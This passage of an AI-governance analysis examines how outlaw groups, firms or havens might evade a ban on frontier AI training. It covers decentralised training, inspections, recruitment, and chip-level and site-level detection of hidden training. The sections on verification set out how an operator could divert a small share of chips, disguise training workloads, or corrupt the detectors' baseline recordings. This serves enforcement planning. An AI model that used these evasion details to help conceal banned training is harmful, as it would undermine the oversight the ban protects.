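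Decentralised training gets round this by sharing corrections rarely. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on different text for a while. The sites then send each other a compressed summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and start the next round from the same updated model. Google researchers published the best-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023.

Covenant-72B is the largest model that anyone has openly pretrained in this way. The training run reported in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) let anyone with suitable hardware join over the internet and rewarded contributors through a cryptocurrency network. Each round had 20 minutes of training (30 steps) and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, needed 8.3 minutes to exchange updates for a model one seventh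 the size. Much of the speedup came from compression, which reduced the data contributors sent to less than 1/146 of a full exchange.

The finished model has 72.7 billion parameters, and its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. On standard tests it does about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is impressive for a group of strangers on ordinary internet connections, but the run used only about half the computation needed to fall under the strictest ban, and Grok 4 took roughly 600 times as much. At most 20 contributors took part in any round, and the average was 16.9. If each brought the minimum of eight Nvidia B200 chips, together they had the equivalent of about 300 H100s. Any group that owned 300 H100s could have done the same training in one small building in two months.

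A secret project also could not gather hardware as Covenant did, by pooling contributions from a community, because the police would see an open invitation to contribute chips too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes such projects from those in which one developer links several clusters of its own. A secret project would have to take the second approach and own or control every site, so it would still have to buy all the chips.

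It would also need more of them, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and their average can be worse than any one of them. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. This wastes little computation when there are few sites, but it can waste up to 85% in the larger runs that Rahman models. Each small site also has limited memory, so the developer ends up training a model that is too small on more text than it can make good use of.

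Rahman nevertheless finds that training on scattered hardware could exceed the limits in every existing or proposed rule. The central cost estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP is $3.8 billion, while 10,000 H100s in one building would cost half a billion dollars and do the same computation in 11 months. The scattered run would also produce a worse model, about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the criminal fortunes of known size, only Prince Group's alleged bitcoin would clearly cover the cost of the scattered run.

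These figures are uncertain. Rahman fitted the efficiency formulas to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B did better than several of the original assumptions, and research on the method continues at Google and elsewhere, so the penalty may shrink. But Rahman also assumes, in the outlaw's favour, that it has all the high-quality text it wants and can operate for two years without anyone revealing the project.

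Splitting up a project makes each site less visible from space and the whole project more visible to people, since every site needs a landlord, an electrician and someone to carry out repairs. It also gives inspectors more chances. If there are N places where a site might be, k of them contain one, and inspectors visit n at random, then:

> chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

Parshall estimates that a two-year training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 sites of 16 chips, and that the United States has about 235,000 places where such a site might go unnoticed. Inspectors would need around 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, for a 95% chance of finding at least one site, while America's workplace safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall assumes that chips do useful work more than twice as fast as the 35% figure implies. A less expert group would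 therefore need more than twice as many sites, and inspectors would need fewer than half as many visits. The estimate also assumes that inspectors always recognise what is there.

Smaller runs are harder to catch through inspections. A 10^25 FLOP run needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 under less favourable assumptions about where the sites could be.

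Whether a 95% chance of discovery would deter a group depends on what it hopes to gain. In a simple model that Parshall borrows from arms control, a rational group goes ahead only if its chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A group that valued the AI model at $1 billion and stood to lose $0.5 billion of hardware would accept up to a two-in-three chance of being caught. A group that expected the AI model to make it unbeatable would accept a much higher chance.

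Rahman rates possible countermeasures separately for states and for non-state groups. Against non-state groups, a chip registry with location checks rates "high", because training spread across many sites needs more chips in total and a registry leaves fewer chips untracked. Whistleblower programmes also rate "high", because more sites mean more people who could report the project. They also need no new hardware. Rahman suggests rewarding people who report illegal training, similar to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has now passed the US Senate. Inspections at short notice rate only "medium".

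These ratings are Rahman's judgement, and nobody has tested them against a real evader. The low rating for inspections seems a little harsh given Parshall's arithmetic, at least for large runs in a country with good electricity records. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers the measures together and concludes that a scattered project is highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI wrote the treaty that the measures are meant to protect, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its reasoning is still fairly convincing for a project with hundreds of sites, but less so for one with a dozen, where a small group of people who trust each other could do all the work.

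## Recruiting and keeping the researchers

A few people who trust each other might keep a dozen sites secret, but they would also have to train the model. Someone has to collect trillions of fragments of text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. Others write the software that splits one model across thousands of chips. Researchers test ideas on small models before anyone risks money on the large one, and post-training needs people who can devise tasks and score the answers.

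Engineers have to keep the chips working throughout the run. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about every three hours. At that rate, somebody has to be on duty day and night, and covering that one post takes four or five people working normal hours.

### How small a team can be

Arcee AI is a San Francisco start-up with about 30 staff, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*. In early 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects in *Arcee AI goes all-in on open models* that 13 people worked on the model every day. The whole effort took six months, produced four models and cost $20 million, including salaries and data.

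Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its weights to process each token (a fragment of text), and it was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). At six operations per active weight for each token, training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the strictest proposed ban would allow. A small team can therefore already train a model that this ban would prohibit.

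Thirteen is an undercount. A partner company, DatologyAI, prepared much of the data, and Atkins called it almost an extension of Arcee's own research team. The data centre's staff maintained the hardware and once took it offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. The 13 were also experienced. Arcee had done post-training for paying customers since 2023, and before the big run it trained models with 4.5, 6 and 26 billion weights, partly for practice.

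Even this team seems to have got little out of its chips. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300s for 33 days, and VentureBeat says these are twice as fast as the previous generation, which includes the H100. If so, utilisation was only about 11%, a third of the 35% in the cost tables above. This was partly because models that use few of their weights at a time are hard to run efficiently, and partly because the chips were new and much of the software did not yet support them. A secret project using unfamiliar smuggled hardware could easily do as badly, and would then need three times the chip-hours those tables assume.

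Teams nearer the frontier are larger. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) counts 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026, 31 of whom appear on all seven. DeepSeek probably needed well over 31 people but well under 356 for any one model, because the 356 did not all work there at once and some probably contributed little. OpenAI and Google employ thousands of engineers, but many of them work on products that an outlaw group would not sell.

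### What is in print and what people learn by doing

Arcee took much of its method from other developers' publications, and its team spent about two months reading papers and choosing a design. It picked an unusual training algorithm, Muon, partly because the Chinese model Kimi had been trained with it successfully, and it built on TorchTitan, a free training program. A criminal or other non-state group could read the same papers and download the same program.

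Even with the papers to work from, Arcee had trouble with the big run for the first ten days. The run would begin well, with graphs just like those of the smaller models, and then parts of the network would collapse after about a trillion tokens. The version that worked used Arcee's own modification of a balancing method that DeepSeek had published. When it released the model, Arcee also described having to decide whether to restart or try to rescue an expensive run that was going badly. People mostly learn to make that decision from experience, and Arcee had at least practised on cheaper models.

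Trying out new ideas raises a similar difficulty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers could have developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100s, too few for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A group with a few chips could generate plenty of promising ideas but would need much more compute to find out which ones work at scale.

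Know-how also spreads among researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes them gossiping, changing jobs, and reconstructing other labs' methods from public information. A secret group could benefit from this until a ban took effect. After that, researchers would publish much less and change jobs less often, and the group's members could not safely ask strangers for advice.

### Who would take the job

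*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. It also estimates that a ban with credible penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though it describes this figure as speculative. Even 1% of 20,000 people would be 200, enough for fifteen teams of Arcee's size, so a group would need to recruit only about a dozen people willing to defy the ban.

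Finding that dozen safely is harder. The paper suggests that police could run sting operations, posing as secret projects to catch willing researchers. Researchers would then have reason to distrust illegal offers, and recruiters would have reason to distrust anyone who accepted one. Good candidates are also easy to identify. The median DeepSeek author had 681 citations, and the median member of the core group had about 1,200. A government could list such people and ask what each of them was doing now.

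Money would attract some researchers, but AI developers do not rely on pay alone. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that DeepSeek is unlikely to be the highest bidder for staff and instead offers shares, a mission and public recognition. It still loses people, including a key developer of an earlier DeepSeek model who now leads a team at Xiaomi. A cartel could not offer public recognition or shares that staff could sell. It could threaten people to stop them leaving, but candidates would presumably know that before they joined. AI companies that decide to break the ban would not have to recruit researchers, since they already employ them.

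### Aum Shinrikyo

A cult can at least offer researchers a mission. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse, attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose, including several with scientific training. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult.

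Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on that research, recounts that the biological programme failed completely. Its head had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin. The liquid had no effect on mice or on a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it, but the cult still sprayed it around the Tokyo area. It later mass-produced a vaccine strain of anthrax without evidence that the strain could make anyone ill, and no human victims are known.

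Aum Shinrikyo's chemists did better than its biologists. The sarin that the cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was impure, but it killed at least 12 people. At the launch of a study of the cult, Richard Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

Training a model seems to fall somewhere between the two. The recipes are public, but Arcee's first ten days show that following them takes some practical judgment. A training run has one big advantage over a secret germ laboratory. The software continuously reports the model's prediction error, so a team usually learns within hours or days that something has broken. Public tests then show how good the finished model is.

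Better feedback would not have helped Aum, however, because it ignored the feedback it had. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership for the failure of its engineering. An AI project under such a leader might well devote its chips to whatever idea excited him at the time.

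Secrecy also slowed the cult's work. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. A group that dismantled its servers after every scare would struggle to complete a training run of several months.

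One unusual cult is weak evidence about other groups. Bleek thinks it failed as much through incompetence as because the task was difficult, and warns that later groups may be more capable.

### Cartel engineers and captives

Drug cartels are more practical, and some of their engineering is impressive. Between about 2004 and 2008, Los Zetas, originally the armed wing of the Gulf Cartel, built a secret radio network across most of Mexico. According to Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico*, Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, who had a small radio shop in Texas and no apparent criminal record, ran the project. He employed a team of specialists, put antennas on volcanoes and powered them with solar panels. The network probably cost tens of millions of dollars, at least about as much as Arcee's whole effort. According to *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016), it lasted six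 years and eventually stretched from Texas to Guatemala.

So a cartel can fund a small expert team for years and get something useful out of it. But the network tolerated faults much better than a training run does. It used ordinary commercial equipment, and each tower was useful on its own. When soldiers knocked one out, traffic could probably take another route, and the cartel could put the tower back after they left. In a training run, a fault in one part of the software can ruin the whole model.

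Traffickers' submarines developed in a similar way. They had been in use for just over 20 years when the US Army study *Narco Submarines* (2014) appeared. Builders could improve them one boat at a time, and when one failed, they lost that vessel and its cargo. The chemists who make methamphetamine for cartels also repeat a known process in batches. A group reproducing last year's model could work in roughly this way, with many small practice runs, but a group trying to surpass the frontier could not.

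Del Toro Estrada's arrest in 2008 also showed how much the cartel had depended on one man. He cooperated with American drug agents and served less than four years, and Mexican forces later seized 167 antennas and 155 repeaters.

The Zetas may have tried to replace him by kidnapping others. Popular Science counts at least 36 engineers and technicians who disappeared in Mexico from 2009 onwards, including nine phone technicians whom gunmen took from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo. The cartel is only suspected of having put them to work. KCUR's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels' Private Phone Networks* (2011) says that the Zetas appear to have gained some of their expertise through kidnapping, but that private phone networks like theirs are relatively simple to build.

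Captives would make poor AI researchers. Captors can test a radio by talking into it, but they can't tell whether a researcher has chosen bad data on purpose, because choices made in good faith can fail too. At $2 per chip-hour, a saboteur who wasted a day of training on 10,000 H100s would cost them $480,000. They would also have to give the researcher a computer and a good deal of privacy to think, which would make it easier for the researcher to send a message out.

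The scam compounds of Southeast Asia show that criminals can force large numbers of people to work at computers for long periods. But the captives mostly persuade strangers to send money, and a supervisor can measure the results in dollars. Such workers could perhaps write or grade simple examples for post-training, but they could not design the training.

Ackerman (2016), in *Comparative Analysis of VNSA Complex Engineering Efforts* (VNSA stands for violent non-state actor), compared these cases with others, such as Hamas's tunnels. He concluded that some armed groups can do impressive engineering in secret, although success is far from guaranteed. Rivinius (2016), in *Designing Danger*, lists the traits that seemed to help: a taste for risk, persistence after failure, long-term funding, access to expertise, and a special unit working somewhere fairly safe. These are hypotheses from a handful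 of cases. The researchers chose the cases because the groups had attempted something ambitious, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

One hypothesis about motive is that armed groups attempt complex engineering mainly when their existing tools no longer work and they cannot get the technology from outside. Secret training therefore seems less likely, because a group that wants AI can usually download it.

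### The Khan network

Insiders can also sell know-how. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium, ran a private network that sold centrifuge designs and parts to the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea. He had learned what he sold while working for a government and on a European company's designs. The network is therefore evidence that an insider can sell a state's secrets to other states, but not that a gang could use them.

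Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. An AI engineer who sold a company's training code would be offering something more complete than those parts, and it would fit on a memory stick. But the buyer would still need people who could adapt the code to different chips and work out why it kept crashing.

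### AI in place of researchers

In all these cases people had to do the technical work themselves, but AI companies increasingly leave it to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means roughly that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

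Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from records of its work in July. Claude models studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated them. The ratings could easily be far off because Claude models were assessing their own company's use of Claude, but a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be only a rating error.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's October securities filing. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

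Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If a small team gained as much, seven people with AI could do somewhat less than 14 without it, so a group with AI would still need at least about half as many people as Arcee's team. A group short of engineers might gain more than Anthropic, which has plenty of them and may be limited by how long experiments take.

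An outlaw group would probably have to use a weaker AI assistant. A company that hosts its own model can watch for users who are training an illegal one, so the safe choice is to run an open-weight model on the group's own chips. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and a few months have recently made an enormous difference. If an open-weight model in August had been as good at research as Claude was in February, it would have led less than 1% of the work at a company like Anthropic. That comparison is crude, because Anthropic's staff were also learning to delegate during those months, but it suggests that an outlaw group using open-weight models in late 2026 still needs most of its experts.

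The group would also need people who can tell good output from bad. In August, Anthropic's automated monitors examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 20,000, or one in every 47,000. Other software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of the most serious. A group with a handful of staff would have to build similar checks or accept the mistakes. It would also lack other companies' private data and unpublished methods, and it would need people to replace broken hardware such as network cards, which a language model cannot do.

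A group that replaced its researchers with AI would need chips even more than before, both to run the AI and to test its ideas, and it would soon have more experiments than it could run. But it would have fewer people to recruit, pay and worry about as informers.

This makes the date of a ban important. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once models can do the research themselves. It therefore proposes preventing the development of such models, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data, and keeping the weights of any that already exist from spreading. If a ban came before anyone had released an open-weight model that could lead most AI research, outlaws would still have to find their dozen experts. After such a release, copies of the model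 would be on thousands of hard drives, and a ban could do little to stop outlaws from using it in place of experts.

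## Firms that break the ban

An AI company has a lawful reason to employ experts, own chips and hold a large electricity contract, all of which a cartel would have to hide. Its money also comes from legal sources, so it can pay its suppliers by bank transfer.

MIRI's list of likely violators includes companies but not cartels or terrorists. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, Aaron Scher considers three kinds of violator. Covert state projects would have secret data centres and good security. Established organisations such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and the start-up Prime Intellect are very good at developing AI and generally obey the law. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might act out of ideology, but Scher expects that if they progress at all, it will be slowly or through some new approach to AI. The paper is about restricting research,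 so it is not a full assessment of threats, but the absence of cartels and terrorists fits the evidence on chips and staff.

### Forbidden training in a declared data centre

A ban like MIRI's would let developers keep answering users' questions with existing models. Their data centres would stay open under inspection, with many thousands of chips running day and night. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to hide only what some of the chips were computing, not the building, the chips or the electricity use.

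A firm that already owns AI chips could break the ban by diverting a small share of them. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100 days on about 33,000 H100s, which is roughly 2% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A group without its own chips would have to spend $1.7 billion on hardware for the same run.

The developer would have to deceive the inspectors and most of its own staff. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies. AI programs could also read all of a company's code and flag forbidden research. Another proposal is for at least five employees from different divisions to regularly sign a statement that no such research is under way. Scher accepts that signatures would not stop a highly competent violator. But if signing a false statement were a crime, the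 signers would have a personal reason to ask questions.

Staff would also have a financial reason to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. On those terms, an engineer whose report led to a $1 billion fine would receive $100 million to $300 million.

A developer might test new ideas on a handful of unregistered chips, which nobody knows how to find reliably, and then use the best ideas in a lawful-looking training run at its main site. To catch this, Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every monitored run for methods that nobody had published before the ban.

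The company would have difficulty making money from the model. Companies normally sell access to their models, and customers would notice one that was much better than its declared training could explain. Scher proposes outside tests for such unexplained gains. The results could only justify further investigation, because nobody can accurately predict how good a model will be from its training run. The company could avoid the tests by keeping the model for internal use, but it would then have to recover the cost of training without revealing the model.

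### Checking what the chips compute

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must establish that an operator has described its declared work accurately and that its chips are doing nothing else. To check the declared work, they can rerun random samples from the operator's logs on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. To look for undeclared work, they can compare the amount of computing the declared jobs should have needed with the amount the chips performed, estimated from measurements such as power use.

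Diversion is hard to detect by adding up the computing, because an inefficient operator could show the same gap between capacity and use as a dishonest one. Arcee, for example, seems to have got only about 11% utilisation from its chips. To notice a 2% diversion, inspectors would have to predict an honest operator's utilisation very precisely, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

Other methods are meant to recognise training directly. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already report, such as power draw, to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions). Their program was right about 98% of the time, but it detected only 43% of the best-disguised training. The readings also come from hardware that the operator controls.

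An external sensor avoids that second problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson gave the detection program only recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training sessions, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

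At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a real training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the method needs a recording of only permitted work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

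A single meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data and found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked well. It required roughly two to four times as much computation, and the meter still detected at least 87% of those runs within a day. But all the data were simulated, and the training run used 90% of the site's AI power, so the results are weak evidence about whether a meter would detect a developer diverting 2% of that power to a banned run.

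None of these methods is ready to enforce a treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, who set out the six-layer scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect operators to be able to get round chip features and sensors until research advances. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification adds that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. They could also limit the speed of the links between servers, which large training runs depend on.

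For its first few years, a ban would therefore depend mainly on people on site. That may well be enough at a company with thousands of employees and resident inspectors, but it looks less reliable at a firm with 1,000 chips and a dozen loyal staff.

### Cloud companies and cryptocurrency miners

A cloud company has chips and power like a developer's, and its customers' work makes illegal training easier to hide. The company could rent capacity to an illegal laboratory and declare the work as something harmless. It would have to fool the same inspectors, and the laboratory would need an identity good enough to pass customer checks.

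For a cloud company, the reward for hosting a banned training run looks poor relative to the risk. At $2 per chip per hour, renting out the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would bring in about $160 million, much the same as the company could charge a lawful customer. If it were caught, it could lose its licence and its lenders, and its chip supplier could stop shipments, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. The company would probably want a share in the model, or a very large premium, before it knowingly took part.

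A bitcoin miner has the power and buildings for AI training but not the chips, and getting chips is the hardest problem for everyone else. The 137 or so legal mines in the United States average about 73 megawatts each, enough for nearly 50,000 H100s. A mine that switched to AI would still draw power day and night, so its electricity records and satellite images might not reveal the change. An inspector inside would see the AI servers, though, and the miner would first have to obtain them without a chip registry detecting it. Its existing site would save it at most about $20,000 of the $70,000 that each H100 costs with its network and building.

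### A wealthy founder

A billionaire founder could pay half a billion dollars for a fast follower's hardware without asking investors, lenders or a board of directors. The money would be legal, and the founder might know many of the right engineers personally. This case does not fit MIRI's list well, because it combines a company's resources with a rogue academic's motives.

The threat of losing customers would not deter a laboratory that never had any, but chip dealers, banks and recruits could expose it. Scher proposes that intelligence agencies watch financial records for signs of chip rentals and hiring, and that police use stings to catch chip owners willing to rent or sell to secret projects and researchers willing to join them. Scher also notes that some violators could reveal their work by publishing findings or organising events because they believe in the cause.

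The new laboratory would have a better reputation and better lawyers than a cartel. But unless its founder had stockpiled chips before the ban, it would start with none and have to buy them in the same illegal market.

### Moving abroad

A company might prefer to move to a country that had not joined the ban. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could easily stop it. Taking AI chips out of the US counts as exporting them even if the company does not sell them, and the president can forbid such exports without asking Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners if there is an unusual threat from abroad.

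The company could hardly move in secret. Smugglers often deal in batches of a few thousand chips, while a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. If it abandoned its chips and started again elsewhere, it would lose its American investors, and foreign banks would have to turn it away to keep doing business in the United States. The US government could also press chipmakers not to supply it. The company might take copies of its models' weights, but Redwood Research thinks a highly capable model that appeared without a visible training run would arouse suspicion.

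This is convincing for companies the size of OpenAI, but much less so for small ones. Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave with their private money, and a 13-person team like Arcee's could move abroad together. They would have plenty of experience but no computers, so they would need a country willing to provide them.

### Whether any country would be a compute haven

Several people expect some country to host firms that break the ban. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, sceptically, OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also predicts that if one country acts alone, malicious actors and high-risk projects will move to where there is less scrutiny. Even the MIRI draft treaty assumes that development would continue elsewhere under a partial ban. Scher and colleagues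 estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban on others, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, doubts that anyone could run a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. Belfield argues that a country that regulates its own AI developers would not want dangerous models trained elsewhere, or its companies undercut by rivals that ignore the rules, so the countries that make chips would have little reason to sell any to a haven. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, they would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose safeguards an international agency had approved. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) contains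 a similar rule.

The two sides are partly talking about different bans. OpenAI's warning is about rules that only some countries adopt while the others can still buy chips, and Belfield's reply assumes that the chipmaking countries act together. The two positions are compatible. *Governing Through the Cloud*, for example, expects projects to flee from one country's rules, and also suggests that the United States could withhold chips from countries that refuse to supervise them.

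The tax-haven comparison is less reassuring than Belfield intends, because many tax havens still exist after decades of complaints from large countries. But a compute haven would be harder to set up, because it needs tens of thousands of machines that it cannot make, while a tax haven needs little more than banks, lawyers and a suitable law.

Belfield's argument has two gaps. It counts on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which leaves out China and Huawei's chips. Belfield also thinks countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new generations make them obsolete within months or years. That is true while the frontier is advancing, but a worldwide ban would halt it, and old chips would then remain useful until they broke.

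Some potential havens already have AI chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent new limits. Pilz, an analyst interviewed by Transformer, said that a country hosting AI chips gains influence over who uses them, and that a Gulf state could train models and send them to China. Washington can use the threat of withholding future shipments as leverage, but export controls cannot recover chips already delivered.

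Such a country would still need a strong reason to host the laboratory. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and visa bans, and for disrupting dangerous projects if those fail. Few governments would defy the United States and China together just to collect rent from a data centre. A government that did would probably expect a share of whatever the laboratory built.

Once chipmakers refuse to sell to a country that shelters a firm, the firm cannot get more chips by itself. The government has to take them from data centres on its territory or arrange to smuggle them in, and then defend the firm against foreign pressure, which turns the firm into a state project. A strict embargo would therefore leave fewer havens, but the firms in those that remained would look like the covert state projects on MIRI's list.

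### Whether punishment deters companies

MIRI remarks that domestic companies tend to be less willing than states to break laws. Most probably are, but even a large and respected company may break the law when a rule blocks an important product, as Volkswagen did. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American pollution limits. They found that they could not satisfy both regulators and customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, so they wrote software that recognised the official test's published driving pattern and cut emissions only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

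Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and employees then misled regulators for over 18 months. DW reports that two former managers were sentenced to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for less. It also reports that the company put the total cost at more than €30 billion.

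An AI developer could cheat as Volkswagen did if it knew when and how inspectors would check its chips. Regulators caught Volkswagen after independent tests of its cars in ordinary use, which is a good argument for sensors that the operator does not control. But outsiders cannot inspect a data centre as they could a rented Volkswagen.

The chip-smuggling cases covered shorter periods. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors describe conduct in 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading on news of the charges, although prosecutors had not accused the company itself. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, resigned the day after his arrest and has pleaded not guilty. According to Fortune, Supermicro had run into trouble over export controls before, so if the allegations are true, that experience did not deter its senior people.

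| Case | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | about nine and a half years | University road tests, almost eight years after it began | $4.3 billion in US penalties; total cost above €30 billion; prison for two managers |
| Supermicro servers (alleged) | 2024 and 2025 | US officials stopped shipments and inspected the buyer's warehouse | Three men charged in March 2026 and a fourth in December |
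| Hao Global | about a year | Not disclosed | Guilty plea; more than $50 million in chips and cash seized from the wider network |

The dates for Volkswagen come from the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. All three schemes ran for longer than the 100 days in which a well-equipped company could finish a training run. A prosecution years later would punish the company but not prevent the model from existing. Investigators discovered all of these schemes, and companies that considered cheating but decided against it leave no record, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often the law works.

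These cases suggest that the size of the fine is not what matters most in deterring firms. Volkswagen's staff had much to lose but went ahead anyway, presumably because they did not expect to be caught. The penalties also fell far more heavily on the company than on the people who made the decisions. The 20-year sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill would at least fall on individuals.

The arms-control formula that Parshall uses, gain ÷ (gain + penalty), gives the highest chance of detection a firm would accept, which roughly indicates which companies to worry about. A firm that hoped to gain $10 billion from a secret model and would lose a $90 billion business if caught should be deterred once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. If the ban had already reduced that business to $5 billion, the firm would accept a chance of up to about 67%. The most dangerous company may therefore be a developer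 that the ban has nearly ruined, with large debts, idle chips and engineers who know how to use them.

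## Starting from an open or stolen model

A failing developer would have its own models to build on, and most other criminal or non-state groups would do better to download a model than to train one. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. A group would need about 1,900 H100s for 100 days to reproduce a model that anyone can download for free.

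Renting those chips would cost only about $9 million, which a leading cartel could easily afford. The bigger benefit of downloading a model is that the group no longer has to hide 1,900 chips for months or find people who can rescue a failing training run.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by a few months. Using an index that combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in May was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

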